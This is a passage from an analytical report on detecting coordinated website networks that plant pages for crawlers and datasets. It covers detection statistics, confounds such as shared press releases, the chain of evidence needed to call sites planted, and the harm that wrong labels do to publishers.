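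A μ of 23.1 means that a typical pair within the group has a p-value of about 1 in 30 billion, and reworded pages on unrelated hosts won't reach that. A μ of 0.23 corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.29, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs. Narrowing the search to one topic therefore makes detection much easier. These figures are a rough guide, because the formulas assume that the investigator can test every pair and that the p-values are independent. Fast tests can work at a weaker signal if most pairs share nothing. Detecting that a group exists doesn't identify its members.

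Using several types of evidence lowers the thresholds further. Three independent types of equal strength would divide them by √3, or about 1.7. The gain was smaller in the 26 operations because most pairs shared only one or two types of action, and different accounts took part in each.

The names test that Metales and colleagues developed shows how such a search could work. Suppose its rates of 91% for one model's rewrites and 1% for independent reports also hold between any two of 10,000 pages on a topic, 250 of them planted. The planted pages would stand out, because the test would link each one to about 227 other planted pages and 98 organic ones, but would link an organic page to only about 100 pages in all.

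Press releases could produce the same pattern, because the test also flagged 17% of pairs of ordinary news articles that shared a source. If 2,000 of the 10,000 pages were reports based on one press release, each would have about 420 links, more than the planted pages. The investigator would find the press release first and still have to examine the smaller group by hand.

### From coordination to planting

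Even proof that sites are coordinated leaves much of the case for planting unproven. That case assumes that the sites share more than independent sites would. The objection is that this depends on which independent sites the investigator compares them with.

One party's control must then be the reason for what the sites share. A common hosting company, web designer or news agency could explain the similarities equally well, as could volunteers who install the same plugin. A shared advertising ID is stronger evidence of common control than a shared template.

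The sites must also appear to be independent of each other. A missing ownership page is not always a sign of concealment, since a small publisher may have forgotten to add one. Invented authors and false addresses are much better evidence of concealment, because nobody creates them by accident.

Finally, the party must have published the pages so that crawlers, search engines or datasets would pick them up. Sitemaps, search optimisation and low readership all have other explanations, so this premise is usually the hardest to establish without internal documents.

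The conclusion is less certain than any of the premises. Suppose an investigator assigns a probability of 95% to the first premise, 90% to common control, 90% to concealment and 50% to the purpose, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then 38%. The investigator can report that the sites are probably under common control and hide it (77%), but should not call them planted.

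### The cost of a wrong label

How strong the evidence has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Labelling a site as planted does less harm on average than leaving it alone if

odds that it is planted > cost of a wrong label / cost of a missed planted site

If the odds that a labelled site is planted are 10 to 1, one in 11 labelled sites is legitimate. That is acceptable for a list of sites to check by hand. If a public accusation against an honest newspaper does 50 times as much harm as missing a planted site, the odds have to be above 50 to 1 to justify making one.

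A wrongly labelled publisher can lose readers, advertisers and its place in search results, and other companies may copy the label into their own blocklists without seeing the evidence. Local and foreign-language publishers are especially at risk of being mislabelled because they often use cheap shared hosting, standard templates and a lot of agency copy. Wrong labels can also distort the data. For example, removing an independent Uyghur site by mistake would increase the already large share of state media among Uyghur pages.

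A wrong label rarely harms the party that applies it. A dataset builder who drops one newspaper from billions of pages will hardly notice the loss, and the newspaper may never learn that it was dropped. Publishing the list of excluded domains, with the reason for each, would at least let a publisher find the mistake and object. Deduplication limits the effect of many near-identical pages without requiring anyone to label a publisher.
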